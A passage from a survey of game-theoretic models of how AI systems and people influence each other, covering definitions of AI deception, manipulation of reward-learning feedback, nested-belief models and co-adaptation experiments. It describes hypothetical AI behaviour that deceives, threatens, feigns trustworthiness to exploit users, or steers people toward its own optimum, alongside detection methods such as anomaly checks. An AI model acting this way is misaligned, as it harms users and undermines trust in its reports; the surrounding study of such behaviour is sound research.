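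Ward and colleagues adapt a harder case from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano. An AI system is rewarded for accurately predicting where a diamond is. It reports the location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, and the human has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. When the guess is wrong, the human has a false belief in the sense above, and the AI knows the truth. But the AI would report the same coordinates even if the human's answer were already fixed, so it does not intend to cause the guess and has not deceived the human under the 2023 definition.

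The definition in the 2022 paper leaves out beliefs and intentions, so it gives the opposite verdict. At an equilibrium, $S$ has an incentive to influence $T$'s decision if some worse policy for $S$ would have led to a different decision, however $T$ best responded. This is an incentive to signal a fact if it disappears in an altered game where $T$ observes the fact, and an incentive to deceive if $T$ would also behave differently in that game. The human with the diamond would stop guessing wrong, so the AI counts as having an incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues argue that such a broad definition may suit safety-critical systems, where people want assurance against every kind of deception. Intention seems harder to leave out when assigning blame.

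Neither definition works well when an AI changes someone's preferences. An AI that changes someone's tastes using only true statements need not create any false belief, so the 2023 definition may not cover it. The 2022 definition misses lies that also change the listener's tastes. Showing the listener the facts would not remove all of the AI's influence, so under this definition the AI has no incentive to signal and therefore none to deceive. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate influence on beliefs from influence on tastes without modelling beliefs explicitly.

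Sahbane and colleagues used the 2023 definition of deception to compare two ways of preventing it in small games. With no safeguard, their agent learned to deceive. One safeguard removes the arrow from the agent's decision to the target's during training, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the target. The other, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with better policies that pass a check for deception in every possible situation. Both produced the best honest policy in the war game. In another game, the agent could earn something only by influencing the target's bet on a number, and one time in ten it would earn more from a wrong bet. With the arrow removed, the agent learned nothing, but shielding again produced the best honest policy.

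This is evidence that a ban on all influence also prevents teaching. It is weaker evidence about strategic humans, because the target's policy stayed fixed throughout training, so the agent learned as if the target were a chance node. The exhaustive check would also become impractical in larger games.

### Manipulating the feedback that another AI learns from

In reward learning, an AI uses a person's feedback to infer what they want. Earlier research had considered an AI that manipulates its own user's feedback. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out that an AI may also have an incentive to manipulate another AI's user, to change what that other AI learns.

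In their example, two teams, each with a human and an AI, make two types of vaccine. A human with preference $\theta$ values $N_1$ doses of one type and $N_2$ of the other at $\theta N_1 + (1-\theta) N_2$. Each human observes only their own $\theta$ and says which type they prefer. The AIs then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. One AI can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless the other team's human withholds honest feedback. That human's best response is to give in, so their AI never learns what they wanted. The threatening AI's ability to commit matters because carrying out the threat would leave its own team without vaccines too.

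They propose that AIs assume all humans want similar things, which they call the shared value prior. Making 50 of each is worth 50 to everybody. Making 90 of the first type is worth $90\theta$, which is better only if $\theta$ exceeds 5/9, and making 90 of the second type is better only if $\theta$ is below 4/9. Suppose the AI assumes that the two humans' values of $\theta$ differ by less than 1/18. If one human prefers the first type and the other prefers the second, their values lie on either side of 1/2, so both are between 4/9 and 5/9. Making 50 of each is then best for both humans. Because the other human's honest answer is now useful information, the AI does better by listening to it than by suppressing it.

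In a longer post with the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that leaves the target worse off. Ward also shows that if a manipulator can make anyone behave in any way, and chooses the behaviour independently of what the target wants, an observer can learn nothing about the target's preferences from their behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the remedy is at best temporary, because an AI that has learned all it can about its own reward no longer needs the other human's answers and can start manipulating. Ward agreed that this was a problem and suggested keeping the AI uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling preferences as changing. In the vaccine game, $\theta$ stays fixed, and the AI manipulates only what another AI learns about $\theta$.

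### When the players have different diagrams in mind

An ordinary influence diagram assumes that every player knows the diagram is correct, knows that the others know this, and so on. People who use AI systems seldom know that much. Suppose that 30 per cent of films in the film game suit the user, who wrongly thinks that the assistant shares their interests. The user trusts every recommendation, and an assistant that is aware of this recommends every film. For each film, the assistant gets 1 and the user loses 0.4, at least until bad films make the user suspicious. The strategic user in the earlier version avoided this loss because they knew the assistant's payoffs. Without that knowledge, a user who is free to choose does about as badly as the passive user from the logs.

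*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams to such cases. Its model contains a set of subjective diagrams, one of which is correct. Each consists of an ordinary influence diagram and every player's probabilities over the whole set. Because each diagram also specifies beliefs, the model can represent what one player thinks another player thinks, to any depth. The only restriction is that players know their own beliefs. Players can be uncertain about each other, as in interactive POMDPs, a related model for computing nested beliefs over time, but they can also disagree about the structure of the game.

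The paper's example is an AI system under evaluation, whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The human sees the true capability, wants to find out whether the AI reports it honestly, and gets 1 for deploying an honest system and −5 for deploying a dishonest one. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. It wrongly believes that the human can't see its capability and is looking for dangerous systems, so it always reports low capability. With probability 0.9 the report is true and the human deploys the AI. With probability 0.1 the report is false and the human doesn't deploy it. The AI therefore averages 0.8, but it would have averaged 1 by reporting honestly. These two policies are not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game that the AI imagines, so a standard analysis of either game would not predict this outcome.

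Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their extended model also has Nash equilibria, but argue that these are often unrealistic when beliefs conflict. In equilibrium, an AI that misunderstands the human's goal would still respond to what the human actually does. They propose stopping the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, finding a best response at the deepest level and working back up. This handles the objection that players may not share beliefs, but requires the modeller to know what each player believes, including any mistakes. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) write in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* that even ordinary causal games have seen little practical use.

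### Drawing a preference that can change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise ways in which an AI can interfere with its own reward, and describes training objectives that remove the incentive to do so. A diagram can similarly show an AI influencing the human preferences by which it is judged. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be chance nodes for the person's preferences before and after the AI acts. Arrows run to $\theta_1$ from $\theta_0$ and from the AI's decision, and an information link runs from $\theta_1$ to the person's next decision.

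The diagram then shows that a recommendation can change what a person does by changing either their taste or their beliefs about the film. Both routes can produce the same behaviour, but adding an information link can distinguish them. If the person can see whether the film suits their original taste, any remaining influence of the recommendation must come by another route, such as a change in $\theta$.

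It is harder to decide which of the person's preferences should feed into their utility node. Bob, whom the AI in the first section exposed to conspiracy theories, is worse off for the exposure according to his natural preferences but better off according to his influenced ones. Suppose Bob has a decision node for clicking, and exposure makes him click where he otherwise wouldn't. If his natural preferences feed into the utility node, this counts as manipulation under Ward's definition. If his influenced preferences do, with all other arrows and probabilities the same, it counts as what Ward calls cooperation, because Bob ends up better off.

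A modeller could instead draw two Bobs, each with his own decisions and payoffs. This gives a well-defined game with ordinary equilibria, but it makes Bob's earlier and later selves as separate as any two players. It also doesn't specify how much the AI should care about each of them.

The diagrams can also cover longer periods by repeating each node at every time step. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) develops a version for repeated decisions, including an example of a consumer who forms habits. The model has only one decision-maker so far, so it does not include another agent trying to influence those habits.

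## Interactive POMDPs: acting on beliefs about the other player's beliefs

An influence diagram shows what each player knows when making a decision. When a person and an AI system meet repeatedly, each also has to keep updating its beliefs about the other, including what the other believes. Interactive POMDPs, or I-POMDPs, describe how a player could update these beliefs and choose actions based on them.

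### Putting the other player into the state

An agent in an ordinary POMDP acts on a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it works out where the action has probably led and reweights each possibility by how well it explains the observation:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

In a standard example, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the door to the prize has a payoff of 10, and opening the door to the tiger has a payoff of −100. Listening has a payoff of −1, and the growl seems to come from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure the prize is behind it, because at 90 per cent the expected payoff of opening is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, the same as for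 listening.

Suppose a second player can also open doors, after which the tiger moves to a random side. A POMDP can include this player only as noise, such as a fixed 10 per cent chance per turn of each door opening. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, instead put a model of the other player into the state. Their I-POMDP for player $i$ facing player $j$ is a tuple $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$, in which

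- $IS_i = S \times M_j$ is the set of interactive states, each of which combines a physical state with a model of $j$;
- $A = A_i \times A_j$ is the set of joint actions;
- $T_i$ gives the probability of each next physical state after both players act;
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of things $i$ might observe, and $O_i$ gives their probabilities;
- $R_i$ is the reward to $i$.

The model of $j$ can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also describe $j$ as a rational planner with a reward function and beliefs, some of which may be about $i$.

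Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that $i$'s actions cannot change the model of $j$ directly. They can only change what $j$ observes, and $j$ then updates its own beliefs. This rules out "mind control", as intended, but it also fixes $j$'s reward function for the whole interaction, so an AI in a standard I-POMDP can change what a person believes but not what they want.

A modeller could get around this by making the preference parameter $\theta$ part of the physical state. The person would then plan to maximise the sum of rewards, each judged by the $\theta$ they have at that step, which is the real-time reward from the first section. With more than two steps left, a far-sighted Bob would seek out the conspiracy theories himself.

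### Updating a belief about a belief

The belief update has the same form as in a POMDP, with extra terms for what the other player does, sees and concludes:

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, T_i(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j) \Pr(m_j' \mid m_j, a_j, o_j).$$

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate it with two players at the tiger's doors. Neither knows where the tiger is, and $i$ knows that $j$ doesn't know. Each hears growls separately, and each can usually hear a creak if the other opens a door. Player $i$ listens, and then updates as follows:

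1. It solves $j$'s decision problem and concludes that $j$ will listen too, so the tiger will stay where it is.
2. It works out what $j$ might hear. A growl from the left would make $j$ 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and a growl from the right would make $j$ 85 per cent sure of the right.
3. It combines these possibilities with the tiger's position. The probability that the tiger is on the left and $j$ thinks so is $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$. The probability that the tiger is on the right but $j$ thinks it is on the left is 0.075.
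4. It hears a growl from the left and no creak, and reweights everything accordingly. It is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5 per cent sure that $j$ thinks so.

These beliefs help $i$ predict what $j$ will do. In another version, $i$ starts with no idea what $j$ believes. After hearing one growl and no creak, $i$ assigns a probability of 0.966 to $j$ listening on the next turn, while the POMDP's noise term would keep this probability at 0.8.

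### Why the nesting has to stop

If $i$ has beliefs about $j$'s beliefs, which are about $i$'s beliefs, a full description of either player's beliefs never ends. (The same regress arises in laboratory games when players choose policies for responding to each other's policies.) Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the regress at a finite level, as Foxabbott and colleagues later did. A level-0 player has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other players as noise. A level-1 player also has beliefs about level-0 players, a level-2 player about players up to level 1, and so on.

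A player that reasons more deeply can always outwit one that stops at a lower finite level, however high that level is. A player that could correctly model everyone, including those who model it completely, would need a model that contained itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this problem to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Solving an I-POMDP takes a lot of computation even with only a few levels. With $M$ models at each level, a level-$l$ I-POMDP requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, so ten models per level would mean about a hundred POMDPs at level 2 and a thousand at level 3. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation by representing the beliefs at each level with a random sample of possibilities. This makes beliefs faster to update but doesn't reduce the number of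 possible plans.

### A recommendation and three replies to it

Suppose an AI assistant recommends basic or premium insurance for each of a user's trips, and premium cover suits 40 per cent of them. The assistant knows which trips those are. The user gets a payoff of 1 for buying the right cover and 0 for the wrong one, but won't find out whether the choice was right until much later. The assistant either earns a commission of 1 on each premium policy or shares the user's payoffs.

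A level-0 user treats the recommendation as a reading from an instrument that is right 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation of premium cover raises the probability that it suits the trip from 0.4 to 0.86, so the user buys it. A level-1 assistant on commission predicts this and recommends premium cover for every trip. The user then has the right cover 40 per cent of the time, and would do better to ignore the assistant and always buy basic. A level-1 assistant that shares the user's payoffs recommends whatever suits the trip.

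A level-2 user can work out how both assistants would behave. Say this user thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the assistant earns commission, and it recommends premium cover:

| Cover that suits the trip | Assistant | Probability before | Chance of recommending premium | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | On commission | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Premium | Shares user's payoffs | 0.10 | 1 | 0.12 |
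| Basic | On commission | 0.45 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Basic | Shares user's payoffs | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that premium cover suits the trip is now only 47 per cent, so the user buys basic cover. The user is also now 88 per cent sure that the assistant is on commission.

Discounting the advice protects the user from an assistant on commission but wastes good advice from one that shares their payoffs. On the first trip, a level-2 user gets the right cover 60 per cent of the time with either assistant. A level-0 user gets it 40 per cent of the time with the assistant on commission and always with the other. That averages 55 per cent, so the extra reasoning gains only five percentage points.

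A level-3 assistant on commission can leave the level-2 user no better off, from the second trip on, than someone who takes everything at face value. It recommends basic cover on the first trip. The user thinks that only an assistant with shared payoffs would do this, so they become certain that it is on their side and buy premium cover whenever it says so. The assistant gives up nothing by waiting, because the user wouldn't have bought premium cover on the first trip anyway.

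These predictions depend heavily on how the modeller defines level 0. If the level-0 user ignored recommendations and always bought basic cover, an assistant on commission would earn nothing whatever it recommended. The model would then not predict what a level-1 assistant recommends, and a level-2 user would have no basis for interpreting the recommendation. Nash equilibrium needs no such starting point, but a game can have several equilibria, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an equilibrium does not tell a player what to do if they expect the other to depart from it. For someone using a new AI system, it seems more realistic to start from how people first react to its messages than to assume that both sides already anticipate each other correctly.

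### How many levels people use

The evidence mostly concerns level-k reasoning, in which a player assumes that the other reasons one level less deeply. Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, fitted a model of this kind to 195 pairs playing a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor received $20 and could send any part of it to a trustee. The trustee received three times the amount sent and could return any part of it.

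The model classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level-0 investors sent little throughout, which tended to make cooperation break down. The others began generously and earned significantly more, and those at level 2 cut their investments towards the end. Brain scans gave the classification some independent support. In level-0 investors, areas involved in learning from rewards responded to surprising repayments. In level-2 investors, the same areas responded to the gap between the investment and what the investor thought the trustee expected.

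The exact counts are less reliable. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) reanalysed the same data and proved that level-0 and level-1 investors behave identically in its version of the model. Xiang and colleagues could separate the two levels only because they also assumed that level-0 investors never learn about their partner. Without that assumption, their model would have predicted investors' choices worse than random guessing.

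Hula and colleagues also found that investors who had briefly met their trustee reasoned less deeply than those with an anonymous partner, perhaps because they worried less about being deceived. If people react to chatbots in the same way, they would scrutinize a chatbot less when it seems familiar, but the experiment only paired people with other people.

How far ahead players plan can matter as much as how deeply they reason. In simulations by Hula and colleagues, a scheming trustee began by returning more than a fair share, then kept more once the investor was sending large amounts. A level-0 investor fell for this until nearly the end. A level-2 investor who planned seven rounds ahead soon became cautious, but one who planned only two rounds ahead lost out for almost the whole game to a level-1 trustee who planned seven. So an AI that plans further ahead than a user might exploit them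 even if the user reasons more deeply.

In cognitive hierarchy theory, a variant of level-k, players expect opponents from several lower levels. Hula and colleagues cite an estimate from this theory that people take about 1.5 steps of reasoning on average. Two or three levels may therefore be enough to describe most people, though one recent model of a sycophantic chatbot and its user has four levels.

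### Noticing deception without understanding it

A user who can't model the assistant's reasoning may still notice that something is wrong. Suppose the level-3 assistant has won the user's trust by recommending basic cover once, and then recommends premium cover for ten trips in a row. An honest assistant would do that about once in 10,000 times. Bayes' rule won't reduce the user's trust, because the user has already ruled out the only other kind of assistant they can imagine. But they could still ask whether honesty is a plausible explanation for the recommendations.

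Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, build this question into an I-POMDP, which they call the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). Their main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

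The receiver considers three simple types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two want as much as possible, but one gains only if it keeps more than 0.1 and the other only if it keeps more than 0.5. The receiver should reject low offers from either self-interested sender until they improve, but accept every offer from a random sender, because rejecting one won't make later offers better.

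A sender that reasons more deeply exploits this by pretending to be the random one. Its first offer is relatively high, which makes both self-interested types look very unlikely, and its later offers are much lower. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so a sequence of low offers is as likely as any other and the receiver keeps accepting. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it needed to keep.

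The ℵ-mechanism applies two tests in each round to every type of sender that the receiver can imagine:

- *Typical behaviour.* The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a program for shrinking files. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than most of them, the type fails. Repeated low offers compress too well to be random.
- *Expected reward.* The receiver simulates how much it should have earned from that type so far. If its real earnings are outside the normal range, the type fails.

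A type that fails either test stays excluded for the rest of the game. If $Z^1_t$ and $Z^2_t$ are lists of which types pass each test in round $t$, the list of surviving types is

$$f_t = f_{t-1} \wedge Z^1_t \wedge Z^2_t.$$

When no types are left, the receiver concludes it is facing a sender it cannot model. It stops relying on its beliefs and, in this game, rejects every later offer, so both players get nothing. The threat works because a sender that reasons deeply enough to deceive the receiver can also predict when the receiver will start rejecting offers.

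With the alarm, both self-interested senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and give the receiver more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The receiver did not always earn more, however. Under some settings, its earnings against the less demanding sender fell by more than half, because the sender eventually set off the alarm, which ended all trade. The more demanding sender would deal with the receiver only when the tests were lax.

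Alon and colleagues also tried a zero-sum game in which a row player knows which of two payoff tables is in use, and a column player has to guess from the row player's moves. A row player who bluffs can get a shallow column player to choose a column that loses 4 a round. A deeper column player recognizes the bluff and wins 2 a round, which the bluffer attributes to chance. With the ℵ-mechanism, the bluffer notices that the column player's choices don't match its expectations and switches to the minimax policy, which makes its worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Here that means playing honestly, and both players end up with 0.

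False alarms are the main weakness. When the sender was random, strict tests often flagged it as a deceiver, and the receiver lost income by rejecting everything. No setting was best against all three senders. The mechanism also attributes any mismatch to a difference in depth of reasoning, when it could come from an innocent mistake or a poor model. Unexpected generosity can trigger the alarm too. Alon and colleagues suggest that such an oversensitive alarm might help explain paranoia in people.

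They propose using something similar to detect chatbots that manipulate their users, but all the players in their experiments were simulated. A real user would need a fairly precise idea of what an honest chatbot would say, and would lose a useful assistant with each false alarm. A milder response than permanent refusal, such as checking the next few recommendations elsewhere, would make false alarms less harmful but would also deter a deceiver less.

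### Training and teaching with adaptive partners

Reasoning about a partner who adapts can also help the two sides work together. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use levels to train an AI for a version of Overcooked, a cooking game that two players can win only by cooperating. They first train simulated humans to work with a set of robot policies that never adapt, then train the final robot to work with those simulated humans. Each stage keeps the earlier players fixed, so the robot and its partners cannot develop private conventions that would be useless with anyone else. A neural network summarises the history of play, which takes less computation than calculating nested beliefs exactly.

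Biswas and colleagues tested the robot with eight adaptive partners it had not met in training. It succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next-best method. In a longer test, its success rate was at least 88 per cent with every partner, while no other method exceeded 76 per cent with any of them.

The simulated humans had learned to wait until they could tell what their robot partner was doing. The final robot learned to expect this, so it committed to a recipe first and let them follow. Training with a fixed partner would be unlikely to produce this form of influence. The influence did no harm here because both players wanted the same thing, but it left the choice of recipe to the robot. Biswas and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real people or with players whose interests conflict.

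*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) did use real people, who taught an AI learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins by placing one card at a time. After each card, the learner commented on what it thought the rule was. It also tracked what the teacher probably believed it knew, allowing for two common biases, including the tendency to look for confirmation of what one already expects. If the teacher seemed to be wrong about what the learner knew, the learner might say that the teacher apparently wanted it to learn that the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about something else. To save computation, Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP only to track beliefs and did not solve it for the best long-term plan.

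Each of the 30 participants included in the analysis taught this learner and two others, which could make equally long comments but only about their own uncertainty. After one of these longer comments, participants chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that modelled their beliefs. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others). But they were no more confident that they understood what it knew, and many said they couldn't tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach.

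## Who moves first: Nash, Stackelberg and co-adaptation games

The outcome of a game can depend on which player commits first. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other (the follower) then chooses a best response to it.

In the first section's game between a user and an assistant, each player gets 1 at the Nash equilibrium, but both get 3 if the assistant leads and commits to *plain*. Letting the user lead would not help. The assistant does better by steering no matter what the user commits to, so the user would commit to *guarded* and both would still get 1.

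An assistant that can commit also has a more selfish option. Suppose it steers with probability $q$, and the user knows $q$ but can't tell when the assistant is steering. Being open is worth $3(1-q)$ to the user and being guarded is worth $2-q$, so the user stays open as long as $q$ is below one half. If the assistant steers slightly less than half the time, it gets almost 3.5 and the user gets just over 1.5. Both do better than in the Nash equilibrium, but the commitment also restores much of the influence that a guarded user would have resisted.

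### One game with five outcomes

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which different kinds of commitment lead to different outcomes. The human picks a number $h$ by moving a cursor, and the machine picks a number $m$. Each tries to keep its own cost low:

$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

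$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The human's ideal outcome is $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, where $c_H$ is zero. The machine's ideal outcome is $h = m = 0$. Neither can reach its ideal alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers.

For a fixed $m$, the human's cost is lowest at $h = m/3 - 2/15$. For a fixed $h$, the machine's cost is lowest at $m = h$. Both equations hold only when $h = m = -0.2$, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

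Now let the human lead. The human knows that the machine will match whatever $h$ they choose, so they can replace $m$ with $h$ in their own cost function. In general, if $BR_M(h)$ is the machine's best response, the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is

$$h^{SE} = \arg\min_h c_H(h, BR_M(h)).$$

Here the human's cost becomes $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which is lowest at $h = 0.2$, where it drops from 0.144 to 0.080. To keep this gain, the human has to stay at 0.2. If the machine stayed at 0.2, the human could reduce the cost further, to 0.044, by moving to about −0.07. But the machine would follow, and the human would end up worse off than at $h = 0.2$.

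The machine can lead in the same way, by committing to $m = -0.08$, the value that is best for it once the human has responded. This lowers the machine's cost only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.016. The table compares these outcomes with two others, which depend on the players' rules for responding as well as their actions.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
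| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine commits to an action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Human commits to an action | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Both hold consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine commits to a rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Conjectures and rules

A conjecture is a player's belief about how the other player will react to a small change in the first player's action. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each player's policy is best given their conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other player really reacts.

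Suppose the machine follows the rule $m = L_M h$, so that it moves by $L_M$ whenever the human moves by 1. Let $L_H$ be how far the human moves when the machine shifts by 1. A human who minimises their cost against the machine's rule has

$$L_H = \frac{7L_M - 5}{5L_M - 15},$$

and a machine that expects this reaction does best with

$$L_M = \frac{1 - 2L_H}{1 - L_H}.$$

If the machine starts by matching the human, $L_M$ is 1 and $L_H$ is −0.2. Given that reaction, the machine should raise $L_M$ to 1.17, which changes $L_H$ to −0.35, and so on until $L_M$ settles at about 1.35 and $L_H$ at about −0.54.

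The machine's cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043, although each update was its best policy given an accurate estimate of the human's reaction. The estimate covered how the human reacts when the machine shifts its action under the current rule, but not how the human would react to a new rule, and the reaction to the new rule raised the machine's cost.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader takes this into account and commits to a rule for responding to the follower. If the machine commits to $m = Lh$, the human's best response is

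$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}.$$

The machine's goal is $h = 0$, so it sets $L$ to 5/11. Suppose the human is at zero and considers moving slightly to the left. If $m$ stayed at zero, this would lower their cost by 2/15 per unit moved. But the rule makes the machine move left by 5/11 of a unit for each unit the human moves, which raises the human's cost by $22/75 \times 5/11 = 2/15$. The two effects cancel, so the human has nothing to gain by moving. The machine gets its ideal outcome without restricting what the human can do.

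The human's cost is then 0.096, which is higher than when the human leads but lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Whether the machine's commitment harms the human therefore depends on the baseline, as it did in the story of Bob. A company that compares its assistant with one users distrust could reach the opposite conclusion from a critic who compares it with one users can steer, even if both use the same numbers.

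### What people did

Chasnov and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, August 2025) ran three online experiments with 20 people in each. Participants saw a bar whose height showed their current cost, with instructions to keep it as small as possible. They could not see what the machine was doing.

One experiment varied how fast the machine adapted. The machine updated $m$ sixty times a second, moving it in the direction that lowered the machine's own cost, at one of seven rates. At the lowest rate, zero, $m$ stayed at −0.2, and people's actions were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium. At the highest rate, the machine matched $h$ immediately, and people's actions were statistically indistinguishable from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

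In these two extreme conditions, the machine follows a fixed rule, so the human has a one-player problem. Participants could find the lowest bar by trial and error, and could lead the machine without knowing that they were leading it or that it was there.

In another experiment, the machine updated its conjecture about the human. It ran ten pairs of 20-second trials, adding a small constant to its action in one trial of each pair to measure how far people moved in response. It then chose the best rule given that reaction. By the end, both sides' reactions were close to the predicted values of 1.35 and −0.54. People's actions had moved towards the predicted outcome but stopped significantly short of it. This shift left the human better off and the machine worse off.

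In the remaining experiment, the machine adjusted its rule to account for its effect on people. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different values of $L$, then moved $L$ in the direction that gave it the lower cost. (A later section covers more general steering methods of this kind.) The machine started by matching the human, with people at about 0.2. After ten pairs, people were close to zero, the machine's own optimum. Their difference from zero was not statistically significant, but with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 and only 20 people, they may well have stopped slightly short. The machine's rule had not quite reached 5/11 either.

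Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when the machine started from a different rule, when it aimed for nine different targets, and when both players had cost functions of a different shape. In every experiment, people's behaviour was consistent with a best response to whatever rule the machine was using. They did worse against the machine that adjusted its rule because it had changed what their choices would lead to. The machine only had to measure its own costs and repeat the comparison, without estimating people's cost function.

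### Why adapting fast can make the machine a follower

It may seem odd that the faster player should be the one to follow. In the experiment on speed, the machine's new action was a weighted average of its old one and the human's:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)m_t + \alpha h_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the adaptation rate. With $\alpha = 0.003$, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap to the human's position. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it takes about a thirtieth of a second.

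A participant can nudge the cursor to see whether the bar shrinks. If the machine is slow, $m$ hardly changes during the test, so the participant learns only the direct effect of moving. Repeating such tests leads the participant to a best response to the machine's current position and, as the machine slowly adjusts too, leads both to the Nash equilibrium. If the machine is fast, it has already reacted by the time the participant looks at the bar, so the participant learns the combined effect of their move and the machine's response, which is what a leader needs to know.

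A difference in speed alone doesn't make the human the leader. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if the human, like the machine, adjusted $h$ by calculating only the direct effect, the two players could come to rest only at the Nash equilibrium, where neither direct effect favours moving. Changing their speeds would not change where they could come to rest. The human leads only because they learn from what happens after they move, which includes the machine's reaction.

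*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested this by changing what people could see. It used five adaptation rates and games in which one or both players controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people played each version. When participants saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle, a faster AI again moved play from near the Nash equilibrium to near the human-led outcome. The study shares several authors with the original, so it is not an independent replication.

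Another 30 participants saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, which showed the cost of each nearby position if the AI stayed where it was. Their actions shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was the worse outcome for them. The grid was accurate at each moment but left out the AI's reaction, so people who followed it were acting like naive learners, who treat the other player as fixed. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid more when the AI was slow, because the grid's predictions then came true, and focused more on their actual cost when the AI was fast.

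The AI's cost was lowest at a medium speed, where it closed half the gap in about a second. The AI's ideal outcome lay halfway between the Nash equilibrium and the human-led one, and at this speed people also ended up between the two. A designer who cared only about the AI's cost could therefore steer people through a setting as innocent-seeming as response speed, although this depends on where the AI's optimum lies.

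### Who leads when people game a classifier

Computer scientists have studied the same question on a larger scale. In strategic classification, an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, and people change the model's inputs in response. Loan applicants, for example, may sign up for extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Researchers have usually treated the organisation as the leader, which publishes its model before people respond.

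Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers can find the emails that get past it. If its owners retrain it every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, a spammer who tailors an email to today's filter will face a different one tomorrow. Spammers then do better to choose the emails that will lead to the most favourable filter after retraining. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower-updating side as leader.

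They also cite a case in which people seem to have used this deliberately. Ride-sharing drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

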